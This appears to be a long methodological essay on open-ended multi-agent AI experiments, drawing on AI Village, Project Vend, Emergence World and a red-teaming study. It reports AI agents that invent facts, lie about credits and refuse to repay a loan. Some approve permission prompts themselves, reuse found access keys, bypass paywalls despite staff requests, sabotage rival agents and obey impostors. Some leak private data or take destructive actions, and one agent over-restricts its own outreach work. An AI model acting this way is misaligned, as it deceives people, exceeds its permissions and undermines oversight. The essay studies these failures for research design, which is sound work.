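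In the most instructive case, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay a loan while trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. It had borrowed about 5,000 units from another user and lost heavily on tennis. It said it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount, because paying would "directly contradict my goal". *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction from the recordings by the pseudonymous observer floomf2653, shows that the agent had the same goal the day before, when it was trying to find a way to repay. In between, someone hacked its account, and GLM-5.2 described the creditors' messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 then changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE" about the loan. On this account, maximizing its goal gave Opus 4.6 a reason to refuse, but GLM-5.2's warning made that reason decisive.

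### Failures that faded

Several of the best-known failures under open goals come from older models. In 2025, o3 and GPT-5 neglected assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. When the goal was to complete as many games as possible, o3 spent the whole week looking for a spreadsheet in its browser history. Tekofsky writes that GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of the year, and that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks where Gemini 2.5 Pro had despaired.

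A preference for administrative work may have persisted after the spreadsheets stopped. In January 2026, when the goal was to elect a leader, the GPT agents left to form a team that ran the election's infrastructure. That spring, GPT-5.4 kept searching the project's history to see what everyone else was doing. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid being assigned new tasks.

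Tekofsky compared two runs of the same charity goal, a rare repeat for AI Village. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the 2026 agents were much more capable. The 2026 agents did most of their promotion among other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The goal did not specify whom to ask for money, and the agents had just spent a week talking to agents outside the project, so recent experience seems to have influenced their choice as much as training did. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller human audience.

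Counting spreadsheet incidents would have shown only improvement between the two years. The open-ended goal allowed the new behavior to appear. This is a good reason to repeat old goals on new models and read the logs again from the start.

### Failure or a different reading

When a goal is vague, a strange result could mean either that the agent failed at the task or that it understood the task differently. For example, the first-aid website is a success if the goal was to produce sound, usable guides, but a failure if the goal was to reduce suffering.

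Kapoor and colleagues blame this kind of ambiguity for much of the confusion about earlier experiments. When Claude agents wrote a C compiler, enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, and critics saw a poor compiler. Both were right by their own standard, but the experimenters had not made clear which standard the run was meant to test. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to state what a run measures.

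Clarifying the goal during the run can help separate the two explanations. After the staff member's objection, the agents dropped arithmetic at once and finished real games, so they had already been capable of the intended task. In a debate tournament in September 2025, by contrast, agents kept drifting off to document supposed bugs although a staff member repeatedly told them to debate, which misreading cannot explain. But changing course when told to doesn't prove that an agent misread the goal, since an agent that understood it and hoped nobody would object would do the same. Clarifying the goal also ends the original experiment. Binksmith writes that the staff sometimes correct a misreading and often leave it alone to see how far the agents will go.

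### Keeping the measurement away from the agent

Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators on what to write down, but they don't require evaluators to put the same words in the agent's prompt. As a compromise, researchers can give the agent a vague goal while keeping a written purpose, a list of predictions and a set of fixed limits.

Something close to this has worked for research tasks. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on them. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6 by the standard of a leading machine-learning conference. The verdict was clear even though the agents had chosen their own route. Their engineering worked, but they made no substantial progress on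 the research questions, partly because they judged poorly what was publishable and drifted away from the instructions. However, conferences already have a standard for a good paper, while researchers who ask agents to reduce suffering would have to write their own.

For the inbox task, the staff could have written beforehand that success meant a suitable answer to everyone who had made contact. They might also have predicted that agents would miss some emails and claim more replies than they had sent. Mass archiving would then have been both a surprise and a failure. The written purpose matters more than the predictions because the staff can use it to judge any behavior, including behavior they didn't predict. Doing the same for the chess tournament would have forced the staff to decide whether a win with an engine counted. They could have recorded the answer without telling the agents.

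A team that hides how it will judge an agent has to accept that the agent may do badly because it lacks information that any employee would get. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent how they would judge it, because otherwise it might have avoided asking for help even when it should have.

Limits are the harder part, because an agent usually has to know about them. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts choosing its own work once its user has been away for 30 minutes, under a policy that rules out payments, publication and destructive changes to the system. The policy leaves the goal open while preventing the worst outcomes, provided that the agent complies or the software enforces it. AI Village requires agents to get approval before they contact people, a rule introduced after a string of unwanted messages. Some agents restricted themselves far more than the rule required.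 GPT-5.6 Luna, whose goal was outreach to other AI agents, filled its memory with its own rules against messaging anyone. Kimi K3 had the opposite problem. In November 2026, a staff member repeatedly asked it to stop getting around websites' paywalls and got no visible reply.

A limit in the prompt can suppress behavior that researchers want to see and still fail to prevent what they want to stop. Where possible, they should build the limit into the software instead, for example with an account that cannot make payments or an email system that holds outgoing messages for review. The goal can then stay vague. The agent may still discover the barrier, but its attempts to get past it are evidence about its behavior.

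## Minimal scaffolding

Guidance is any part of a scaffold that steers an agent's choices, such as a prompt line forbidding spending, a procedure, an assigned role, a checklist or a supervising agent. An account that cannot make payments instead removes an affordance, which is something the agent is able to do. A scaffold described as "minimal" may have little guidance, few affordances or both, and the difference matters a great deal in experiments meant to elicit surprising behavior.

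An agent makes a decision only when it has several possible actions and nobody has already chosen among them. Szeider's agents had no task and almost no guidance, but they could only store notes and write to an operator, so all their choices took the form of text. Kapoor and colleagues gave their App Store agent administrator rights on a Mac, a view of the screen and control of the mouse, and left OpenClaw close to its default settings. In trial runs, some commands hung because macOS was waiting for a person to grant permission, so the agent took screenshots and clicked the approval itself. Later, when the agent could not find its login details, a team member suggested reusing the ones it already had. The agent then found an access key in a hidden folder and continued without signing in. It could not have done either of these things with only a tool for submitting apps.

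Little guidance and wide affordances therefore leave the most decisions to the model. But an agent can only break rules it has been given, so it is worth including a few that are easy to check and barely restrict it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) limited the length of their research agents' papers and set a minimum time for exploring ideas. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both final papers were too long.

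### Project Vend before and after

The prompt for the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic published in part, consists mostly of facts. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it owned a vending machine, that it should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also gave the starting balance, some addresses, the machine's approximate capacity and Andon Labs' hourly fee for physical work. The agent could deal with customers, set prices, search the web, write emails and keep notes.

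The published excerpt has no instructions on how to set prices or when to give discounts. Claudius made these decisions itself, mostly badly. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. A rule to check the cost before quoting a price might have prevented the losses on the cubes, but then Anthropic would not have learned that the model quotes prices without checking costs.

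For the second phase, Anthropic changed the model, the affordances and the guidance:

| Change | Kind | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Model | None reported separately |
| Customer records, visible purchase costs, a web browser, payment links, reminders | Affordances and information | The product research tools helped a lot |
| Compulsory check of price and delivery time before each quote | Guidance | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
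| A "CEO" agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions | Guidance | Discounts down about 80 percent and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A separate agent for merchandise, Clothius | Guidance and affordances | Many products sold at a decent profit |
| Firmer prompts | Guidance | Fewer unwise discounts |

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius's prices became more ordinary, but it still behaved oddly in situations that no procedure covered. An employee asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, and Claudius and its CEO were ready to sign when another employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When somebody reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it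 offered was below California's minimum wage.

The CEO shows that extra guidance can also produce surprises. Unlike a written procedure, which removes a decision from the agent, a supervising agent adds another model that makes its own decisions. Anthropic introduced the CEO partly to stop the indiscriminate discounts, but it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. It approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. The fall in discounts overstates how strict it was, because refunds and store credits cost the shop the whole sale. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed the prompts.

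These results don't show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic kept altering the setup and says there was no clean break between the phases. Some of the changes had nothing to do with the scaffold. Employees grew tired of haggling, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes and suspects that the CEO may have done more harm than good. Both judgments are plausible, but Anthropic did not test them by running the shop with and without each addition.

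The Wall Street Journal came closer to a comparison in late 2025, when it ran the old version of the shop in its newsroom for about a week and then the new one, with many of the same customers. But the new version again had both a newer model and a CEO, and the journalists had already had a week of practice. They talked both versions into giving away their stock, so the better results at Anthropic did not carry over to more determined customers.

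### The agent that thought it was trapped

A thin scaffold can also produce false surprises, which seem to reveal something about the model but come largely from a fault in the setup. The best-known possible example is from AI Village, where agents get a whole computer and little advice on how to use it. In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to make the most profit from an online merchandise store, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of the competition convinced that its computer was broken.

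*I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is the agent's own account, with corrections from AI Village's staff. The agent complained of a "Publish" button that did nothing, a drawing program that kept opening, a folder it could not reach and a broken terminal. The staff say most of these "bugs" were misclicks and wrongly completed forms, although the terminal really was faulty at one point. The agent emailed the project's help desk but ignored the reply. On July 9, when its store had already been online for several days, it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". In the passage Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, the agent blames "a fundamentally broken environment".

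The next day, a staff member found that the agent was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool that finds a button's coordinates. After a restart, it managed to list its T-shirt and finished with four sales and $22 in profit.

The misclicks depended on both the model and the interface. Other agents opened stores with the same tools, and Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126. But if the agents had been able to list a product with a text command, Gemini would not have had to click any buttons to do it. Binksmith writes that Gemini agents are now also told to look up the coordinates before every click and never to combine two actions in one response.

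The interface does not explain why Gemini blamed the computer, as a later episode helps to show. By June 2026, the same agent believed that a "hostile adversary" was blocking its network, so the staff asked the other agents to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) recounts that the other agents persuaded Gemini to run two text commands, one to contact a website and one to simulate installing a program. Both worked, and Gemini withdrew its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the intervention took nine minutes and that the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later. Gemini went back to its assigned goals, but it kept misclicking and now blamed bugs for its failures.

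So the agent stopped blaming an adversary without getting any better at clicking, and it still looked for the fault outside itself. That suggests the habit of looking for outside faults is separate from the misclicks, though all of this happened to one instance with one long memory. Gemini 3 Pro provides some evidence that related models share this habit. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes how a staff member told the agents that the bugs they reported were mostly their own mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro then asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. When they could not be reproduced, it recorded in its memory that it had debunked them itself. But the two Geminis had been reading each other's messages, so this isn't independent evidence.

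The plea for rescue is less useful to researchers than the mundane behavior behind it. The agent made errors, attributed them to its environment and did not run a simple check. A team could test whether other models do the same by giving them a deliberately awkward interface.

False or incomplete information in the scaffold can cause similar confusion. On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next morning, it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this, but notes that Claudius had discovered some deception in its setup. For example, its instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack. The prompt also called it the owner of the machine and gave it a "home office", although it said that Claudius was a digital agent. Nobody has reported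 rerunning the shop with an accurate prompt, so it is unclear how much the setup contributed.

### What a general scaffold hides

Tekofsky warns that AI Village's general-purpose scaffold may understate what agents can do in particular fields. For instance, an agent that can send email through a direct connection may struggle with the buttons in Gmail. This handicap varies greatly between models. ComponentBench tests models on 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a slider or picking a date, using different views of the same page. In its *Model Comparison*, GPT-5 mini passes 83.1 percent of tasks when it receives the page as a text outline, but only 49.0 percent when it has to work from pixels. GPT-5.4 passes 81.5 percent with text and 83.8 percent with pixels.

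Small differences in the success rate per step compound over a long task. If listing a T-shirt took ten steps with no retries, GPT-5 mini would succeed about 16 percent of the time at its text rate and less than once in a thousand tries at its pixel rate. Real agents can retry, but this helps explain how an agent can spend days on a form. Kapoor and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which the tasks agents could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a screen than when they could work in text.

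AI Village later tested its scaffold by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Binksmith writes that over four months the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. This suggests that AI Village loses little by not using a better general-purpose scaffold, though the comparison was informal and involved only one instance of each, and a poor interface may hinder weaker models more. Developers have also built specialized scaffolds, such as software that helps models play *Pokémon* by describing the state of the game, so that the models do not have to rely on their poor vision. Binksmith expects such tools to improve results in most fields, but points out that they make it hard to tell how much of the problem the model solved and how much the programmer did.

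A model that cannot use the tools may never appear in the results. AI Village retired Grok 4 because it could not work out how to call the project's functions. Kirgis and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 4.8 after GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively in a pilot. Grok 4 and GPT-5.3 Codex might have behaved in interesting ways with a tool format they could handle.

### Testing the scaffold

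The easiest precaution is a dry run, a trial of the whole setup before the experiment begins. Kapoor and colleagues did two before their App Store run and fixed several problems. They stopped each one before the agent submitted anything, to avoid adding to Apple's queue. In a good dry run, the agent uses every tool at least once and somebody checks that everything in the prompt is true.

Dry runs don't catch every problem. In the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models kept crashing the session. Each time, they restarted the agent with a short summary, so it lost some of its context. This happened 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. They doubt that it affected the results much, because the papers from both runs were bad in similar ways. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two agents were also working on different questions.

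After a dry run, a team looking for surprises should repair faults such as a broken button or a false statement in the prompt, because they can cause false surprises. It should be careful about adding rules against whatever the agent did wrong, since these may prevent real surprises. If the agent gives away stock in the trial, the team should record this as a finding and leave the prompt unchanged, at least for the first full run.

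The team can add the rule later as a test. If the behavior then stops, the rule was enough to prevent it, and if it continues, a missing instruction was probably not the cause. Kirgis and colleagues saw their pilot agents commit to an approach too early, so they told the agents in the main runs to explore for longer. One agent in the main runs planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, having tried only the first.

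To tell whether a behavior comes from the model or the interface, researchers can give the same agent the same task through a graphical and a text interface. If Gemini had been able to list its T-shirt by command and had still complained of sabotage, misclicks would not have been the cause. A person can also repeat the agent's steps on the agent's own computer, as Gemini 3 Pro requested. In both tests, researchers should use a fresh copy of the agent as well as the original, because an agent with a memory full of supposed bugs could keep complaining after the interface works.

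Changes to the scaffold are easiest to interpret when tested one at a time. Project Vend's table lists six changes. Testing each alone against the original shop would take seven runs, and testing every combination would take 64. Even seven runs is a lot when each takes a month, and with only one run per setup, differences could still be due to luck. A team could instead rerun only the relevant part of the task, for example by asking for a quote on a tungsten cube 20 times with the compulsory check and 20 times without it. Testing changes one at a time can also mislead when two of them depend on each other. For example, an instruction to research prices does little if the agent can't look them up.

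Changing the model and the scaffold together is still useful for finding out whether a behavior persists. Kirgis and colleagues worried about "scaffold overhang", in which a broken tool or a missing instruction hides a model's ability. They repeated one of their two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw many of the same failures. Those failures therefore don't depend on the original model, Claude Opus 4.8, or the original scaffold, OpenClaw. If the failures had disappeared, as the losses did in Project Vend, the researchers could not have told from the rerun whether the new model or the new scaffold was responsible.

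Even this kind of check depends on how broadly researchers describe the behavior. Kirgis and colleagues count poor budgeting among the failures that recurred. But the original agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent the same amount in just over two days and had no money for the remaining almost 100 hours.

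## Mixing models from several developers

A team can compare models by running them separately, as Kirgis and colleagues did when they repeated a project with GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Village and one of the towns in Emergence World instead have mixed populations, in which the agents run on models from different developers.

One reason to mix models is that copies of a single model tend to do the same things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch with the identical name. It also describes a fiction workshop with no set subject, where several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Thirty copies of a model therefore provide thirty times the agent-hours of one copy but much the same set of likely behaviors,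 while a different model adds its own common and rare behaviors.

Agents can also surprise researchers by how they treat each other. Akkil and colleagues point out that developers mostly evaluate models in isolation, with fixed tests. Those tests may never include a confident false message from another company's agent, or a neighbor that keeps setting fire to buildings. Habits that do little harm in one agent can do more harm together, for example if one agent makes up details and the others believe whatever it tells them.

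### The contact list that never existed

This happened in AI Village in 2025, when four agents were organizing an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with "93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although people in the chat repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

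Tekofsky estimates that the search took each agent more than eight hours, or at least 32 agent-hours in total. She writes that o3 habitually filled gaps with plausible placeholder data and later treated the data as real. AI Digest reports that the other agents tended to accept claims without checking them and record them in memory. The staff removed o3 after it had spread invented information for months.

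The two habits clearly reinforced each other, but it is less clear that the agents needed to come from different developers. o3 could waste time on its own, and once spent a week looking for a spreadsheet. Groups of agents running the same model can also agree on something false. Anthropic gave groups of four such agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups using the other models only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Four Claude agents might have believed in the list just as firmly if one of them had invented it.

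Newer models may be harder to fool. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted informants, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62 percent.

### Measuring how much the agents differ

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared mixed and single-model groups over 208 runs. Seven models from several developers discussed a fictional project, usually a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The two-line system prompt gave each agent its own nickname and those of the other agents, but assigned no roles. Two language models then coded all 13,786 messages for behaviors such as taking the lead, agreeing and giving technical detail.

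El Kandoussi used cosine similarity to compare how often the agents showed each of five behaviors. The similarity is 1 if two agents show the behaviors in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common.

| Group | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Seven models, neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| Same, without the list of other agents | 0.56 |
| Same, without the agent's own nickname | 0.68 |
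| Seven models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Seven models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

The mixed group was much more varied than the copies of LLaMA, but with an empty prompt even seven different models behaved almost identically, so scaffolding can be too minimal. Removing either line of the prompt alone had no statistically significant effect, so it isn't clear which line mattered, but there is no harm in including both.

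The agents' names are another design choice that is easy to change. El Kandoussi found that when agents could see real model names such as "GPT-OSS 120B", all of them gave more technical detail and did less leading and agreeing. AI Village's agents go by their model names, which may make them more alike than they need to be. Emergence World tells each agent which model it runs on but gives the agents names such as Kade and Flora, so El Kandoussi's result may only partly apply there.

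The comparison has two weaknesses. Only LLaMA 3.3 70B was tested in single-model groups, and copies of another model might have varied more. The mixed groups also contained an eighth agent that El Kandoussi had deliberately set up to fail, and its error notices gave the others something to respond to. The single-model groups had no such agent.

El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone. Only 4.2 percent of messages then showed any of the five behaviors, compared with 64.3 percent in the mixed groups. Some of this gap is inevitable, because an agent running alone has nobody to agree with. But technical detail, which an agent can provide alone, also fell from 39 percent of messages to 4 percent.

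These agents could only talk, so the study is better evidence that mixing models varies conversation than that it varies actions. It cost about $300 in total, or $1.44 per run. At that price, a team could try several combinations of models and prompts before giving any agents email accounts.

### Emergence World's five towns

Akkil and colleagues let their agents act as well as talk. Each of the five towns had ten agents and ran for 15 days. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the software allowed all three. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke these rules.

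| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations in its own town | Agents in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 3 | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 3 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 2 | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the population around it, and call this "normative drift". They see it working in both directions, with Grok improving in mixed populations and Claude getting slightly worse.

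For Claude, the study counted 3 crimes in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, was responsible for all three, on day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The study defines crimes as punches, thefts and arson, so the threat arguably should not count.

Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the all-Claude town, where it broke no rules. If its three violations had fallen at random among those 5,948 actions, all three would have landed in the mixed town 33 percent of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats one outburst as three independent events.

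The episode also looks more like retaliation than drift. An agent adopting its neighbors' norms would probably break more rules over time, sometimes against agents that had done nothing to it. Kade broke no rules on any other day. Nobody in the all-Claude town burned anything, so Kade had no comparable provocation there. The episode shows only that a Claude agent can steal from an agent that keeps burning its home. Researchers could test this easily by having a script do the burning.

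The result for Grok is based on much more data. At the rate in their own town, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority".

Grok may simply have met less retaliation. In the all-Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start, the victim immediately punched back, and such exchanges continued throughout the run. If each violation provokes r more on average, one unprovoked violation leads to 1/(1−r) in total, counting the first. That is 10 violations if r = 0.9 and 1.1 if r = 0.1. Grok agents could therefore commit about a ninth as many violations among neighbors that rarely hit back, even without adopting anyone's norms.

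The comparison is also uneven. The all-Grok town died out within four days, and Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. Violations also varied among the Gemini agents. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed three, even though its role description included an instruction to provoke conflict.

Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say the overall outcomes were consistent while the numbers varied, but they publish figures from only one run per town. A tenfold drop like Grok's could well persist despite that variation, but the whole effect for Claude could disappear in a single rerun in which nobody provoked Kade.

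The mixed town also produced an incident much like the contact list. After most inhabitants had died, the survivors proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for it anyway, and the two Claude agents published a welcome letter. The false status message was a fault in the scaffold, and the agents had reason to recruit only because so many had died, so mixing models contributed at most indirectly.

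### Failures that mixing can hide

A team that ran only the mixed town would have seen Grok break the rules in 0.4 percent of its actions, with no reason to expect that ten Grok agents would wipe themselves out in four days. It would also have missed Claude's lies about having run out of credits. An audit confirmed 18 of these lies in the all-Claude town and none by Claude agents in the mixed one.

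Many companies will run large numbers of agents on a single model. A failure that requires several copies of that model to provoke or believe each other is less likely to occur when other models surround each copy. A mixed population therefore cannot replace single-model groups, even for a team that only wants as many surprises as possible.

### Different models with the same blind spots

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models from different developers catch each other's mistakes. Panels of agents assessed computer code, résumés or scientific papers over five rounds, with each agent seeing the panel's earlier assessments. The scores converged, moved toward the ends of the scale and became harder to change. In the hiring task, the researchers instructed one agent to be biased for two rounds. The bias spread to the others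 and persisted after the researchers removed the instruction, much as o3's invention persisted in other agents' memories.

Ganesh and colleagues then gave the agents on a panel different models and rotated them among the roles. The problems persisted, which they attribute to blind spots that models from different developers share. In the coding task, panels using different models approved code with the same kinds of security flaw. The study covers only structured panels that give numerical scores, so it does not show that mixed agents behave alike when they can choose what to do. But it is a good reason not to count on a Gemini agent to notice a Claude agent's error. In AI Village, models from three developers looked for the same list that did not exist.

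Long conversations can also become repetitive regardless of which models take part. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three agents talk without a topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but their meaning stayed close to where it had started. Thirteen kinds of intervention, including mixing model families, failed to fix this reliably. Making the output more random was particularly unhelpful. One model used about 36 times as many different words at the highest randomness setting as at the lowest, but the range of its meanings shrank.

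Most of these interventions had only three runs per condition, so mixing might still have a modest effect. The agents also had no tools, customers or news, and Kong and colleagues limit their conclusion to such closed systems. But open-world agents can also end up talking only to each other, as Claudius and its CEO did when they chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Occasional outside input may not be enough to prevent this kind of conversation, since interrupting the agents with unrelated material every 30 rounds did not work for Kong and colleagues.

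The most favorable evidence for mixing is in an appendix to *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three agents wrote research proposals, and the researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. Their main finding is that variety depends on how a group is organized. When all agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, groups playing first-year PhD students averaged 2.76 distinct ideas per topic, and groups playing experts from different fields averaged 2.20.

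Replacing two of the three copies with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 raised the experts' score by 34 percent. For the students, a test on five topics showed no gain, but a test on 20 topics showed a gain of about 24 percent, with higher scores on 19 of them. The larger test deserves more weight, although Chen and colleagues emphasize the smaller one when they conclude that mixing does not help groups of students. The smaller test also had only 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which leaves less room for distinct ideas. On these figures, mixing models adds about as much variety as changing how the group is organized.

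However, Chen and colleagues compared the mixed groups only with DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o alone produces more varied proposals than DeepSeek-V3 alone, adding it would raise the score even if the models had no effect on each other. El Kandoussi's comparison with LLaMA has the same problem. To show that the mixture itself matters, researchers need to test a single-model group for every model in it.

Researchers can also create conflict without mixing models. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Because all three agents ran the same model, differences between models could not have caused the conflict. A team that wants conflict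 it can explain may therefore do better to start by giving agents incompatible goals.

### Tracing a surprise to one model

In a mixed population, a strange action could come from the agent's model, its role, its memory, the other agents or some combination. Emergence World never changed which model played which role in its mixed town, so Claude was always the risk researcher and Gemini always the resource strategist.

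*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) separated the effects of model and persona by having different models drive the same persona in different runs. The study ran 214 simulations of a social network with 20 to 40 agents, each with a persona taken from a real agent on Moltbook. A persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss-20b wrote its posts and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. The persona and all other model assignments stayed the same, so the persona can't explain the difference.

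An agent's model explained 10.2 percent of the variation in comments per post in networks with two models and 31.7 percent in networks with four, while the persona's share fell from 8.6 to 5.6 percent. Roytburg and Ippolito take this as a sign that an agent's model matters more when a network mixes more models. But some of the increase probably comes from which models were included, because every four-model network had both gpt-oss-20b, the most popular model, and Magistral-Small, the least popular, while only a tenth of the two-model networks did.

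A similar design can be used for surprises. A team first runs a group with only one model, for each model in the mixture, and then the mixed group. It then reruns the mixed group with one agent's model replaced, keeping that agent's name, role, tools and starting memory. For the contact list, the comparison would look like this:

| Group | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Four copies of o3 | Whether o3 also believes lists invented by its copies |
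| Four copies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Whether the problem can arise without o3 |
| The original four agents | How often the problem recurs |
| The original group with Claude in place of o3 | Whether o3 has to be there |
| The original group with o3 in place of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Whether Sonnet's response, such as creating the empty file, matters |

If replacing either agent stops the false belief from spreading, the cause is probably a combination of the two models' habits. If it still spreads after every replacement, the team should suspect the prompt, the memory system or the group chat. Replacing one model also changes what the other agents experience, so the team needs to look at the whole group's behavior.

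One run of each group would not be enough. If the belief spread in five out of ten original runs and in none of ten runs without o3, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. With two out of ten against none, it would arise by chance almost half the time. Ten runs of each of the five groups, at 32 agent-hours per run, would take 1,600 agent-hours. At $10 per hour, that would cost $16,000, not including the cost of reading the logs.

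Testing only part of the sequence is much cheaper. The team could use a script to announce the list to four agents, then watch for an hour to see whether they search for it. Ten such runs for each of four models would take 160 agent-hours and cost $1,600. This would measure how readily each model acts on the claim, but not how often o3 would make it.

Four models can fill four roles in 24 ways, but four runs are enough for each model to take each role once. This separates the effects of the models from the effects of the roles on average, although it can miss effects that depend on a particular pair of neighbors. A team looking for surprises can postpone most of these runs until it finds something worth explaining. It should not wait too long, because developers retire models, and a swap is impossible once one of the original models is gone.

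## Adversarial visitors

Besides mixing models, a team can invite visitors who want to make the agents fail.

Hostile visitors find failures quickly because they adapt to what works. Suppose a failure needs three unusual steps, each with a 1 in 20 chance of happening in an ordinary conversation. All three happen together in about one conversation in 8,000. A visitor who can see when a step has worked can retry each one separately, which takes about 20 attempts per step, or 60 in total. The advantage shrinks if the agent becomes more cautious after each attempt or forgets what it has already agreed to.

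Visitors also bring ideas that the designers lacked, because they know and want different things. Customers of an AI shop look for free goods, while security researchers look for private data. But even a large number of visitors may miss a weakness that nobody would enjoy or profit from exploiting.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues studied six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could use email, Discord, the command line and 20 gigabytes of storage, and each had an owner who set it up and controlled its permissions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty invited researchers tried to break the agents in any way they could think of, usually as non-owners.

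Shapira and colleagues write that their goal was "not to statistically estimate failure rates" but to establish that critical vulnerabilities exist. They count at least ten significant security breaches and describe eleven cases in detail. One of the eleven was a success, in which an agent taught another how to download research papers. Most of the others fall into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | What happened |
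|---|---|
| Obeying non-owners | Agents ran commands and moved files for almost anyone whose request did not look harmful. One accepted an impostor as its owner and emailed a false accusation to all its contacts. |
| Disclosing data | One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, then handed over the whole email that contained it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. |
| Destructive actions | An agent disabled its own email, removed researchers from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. |
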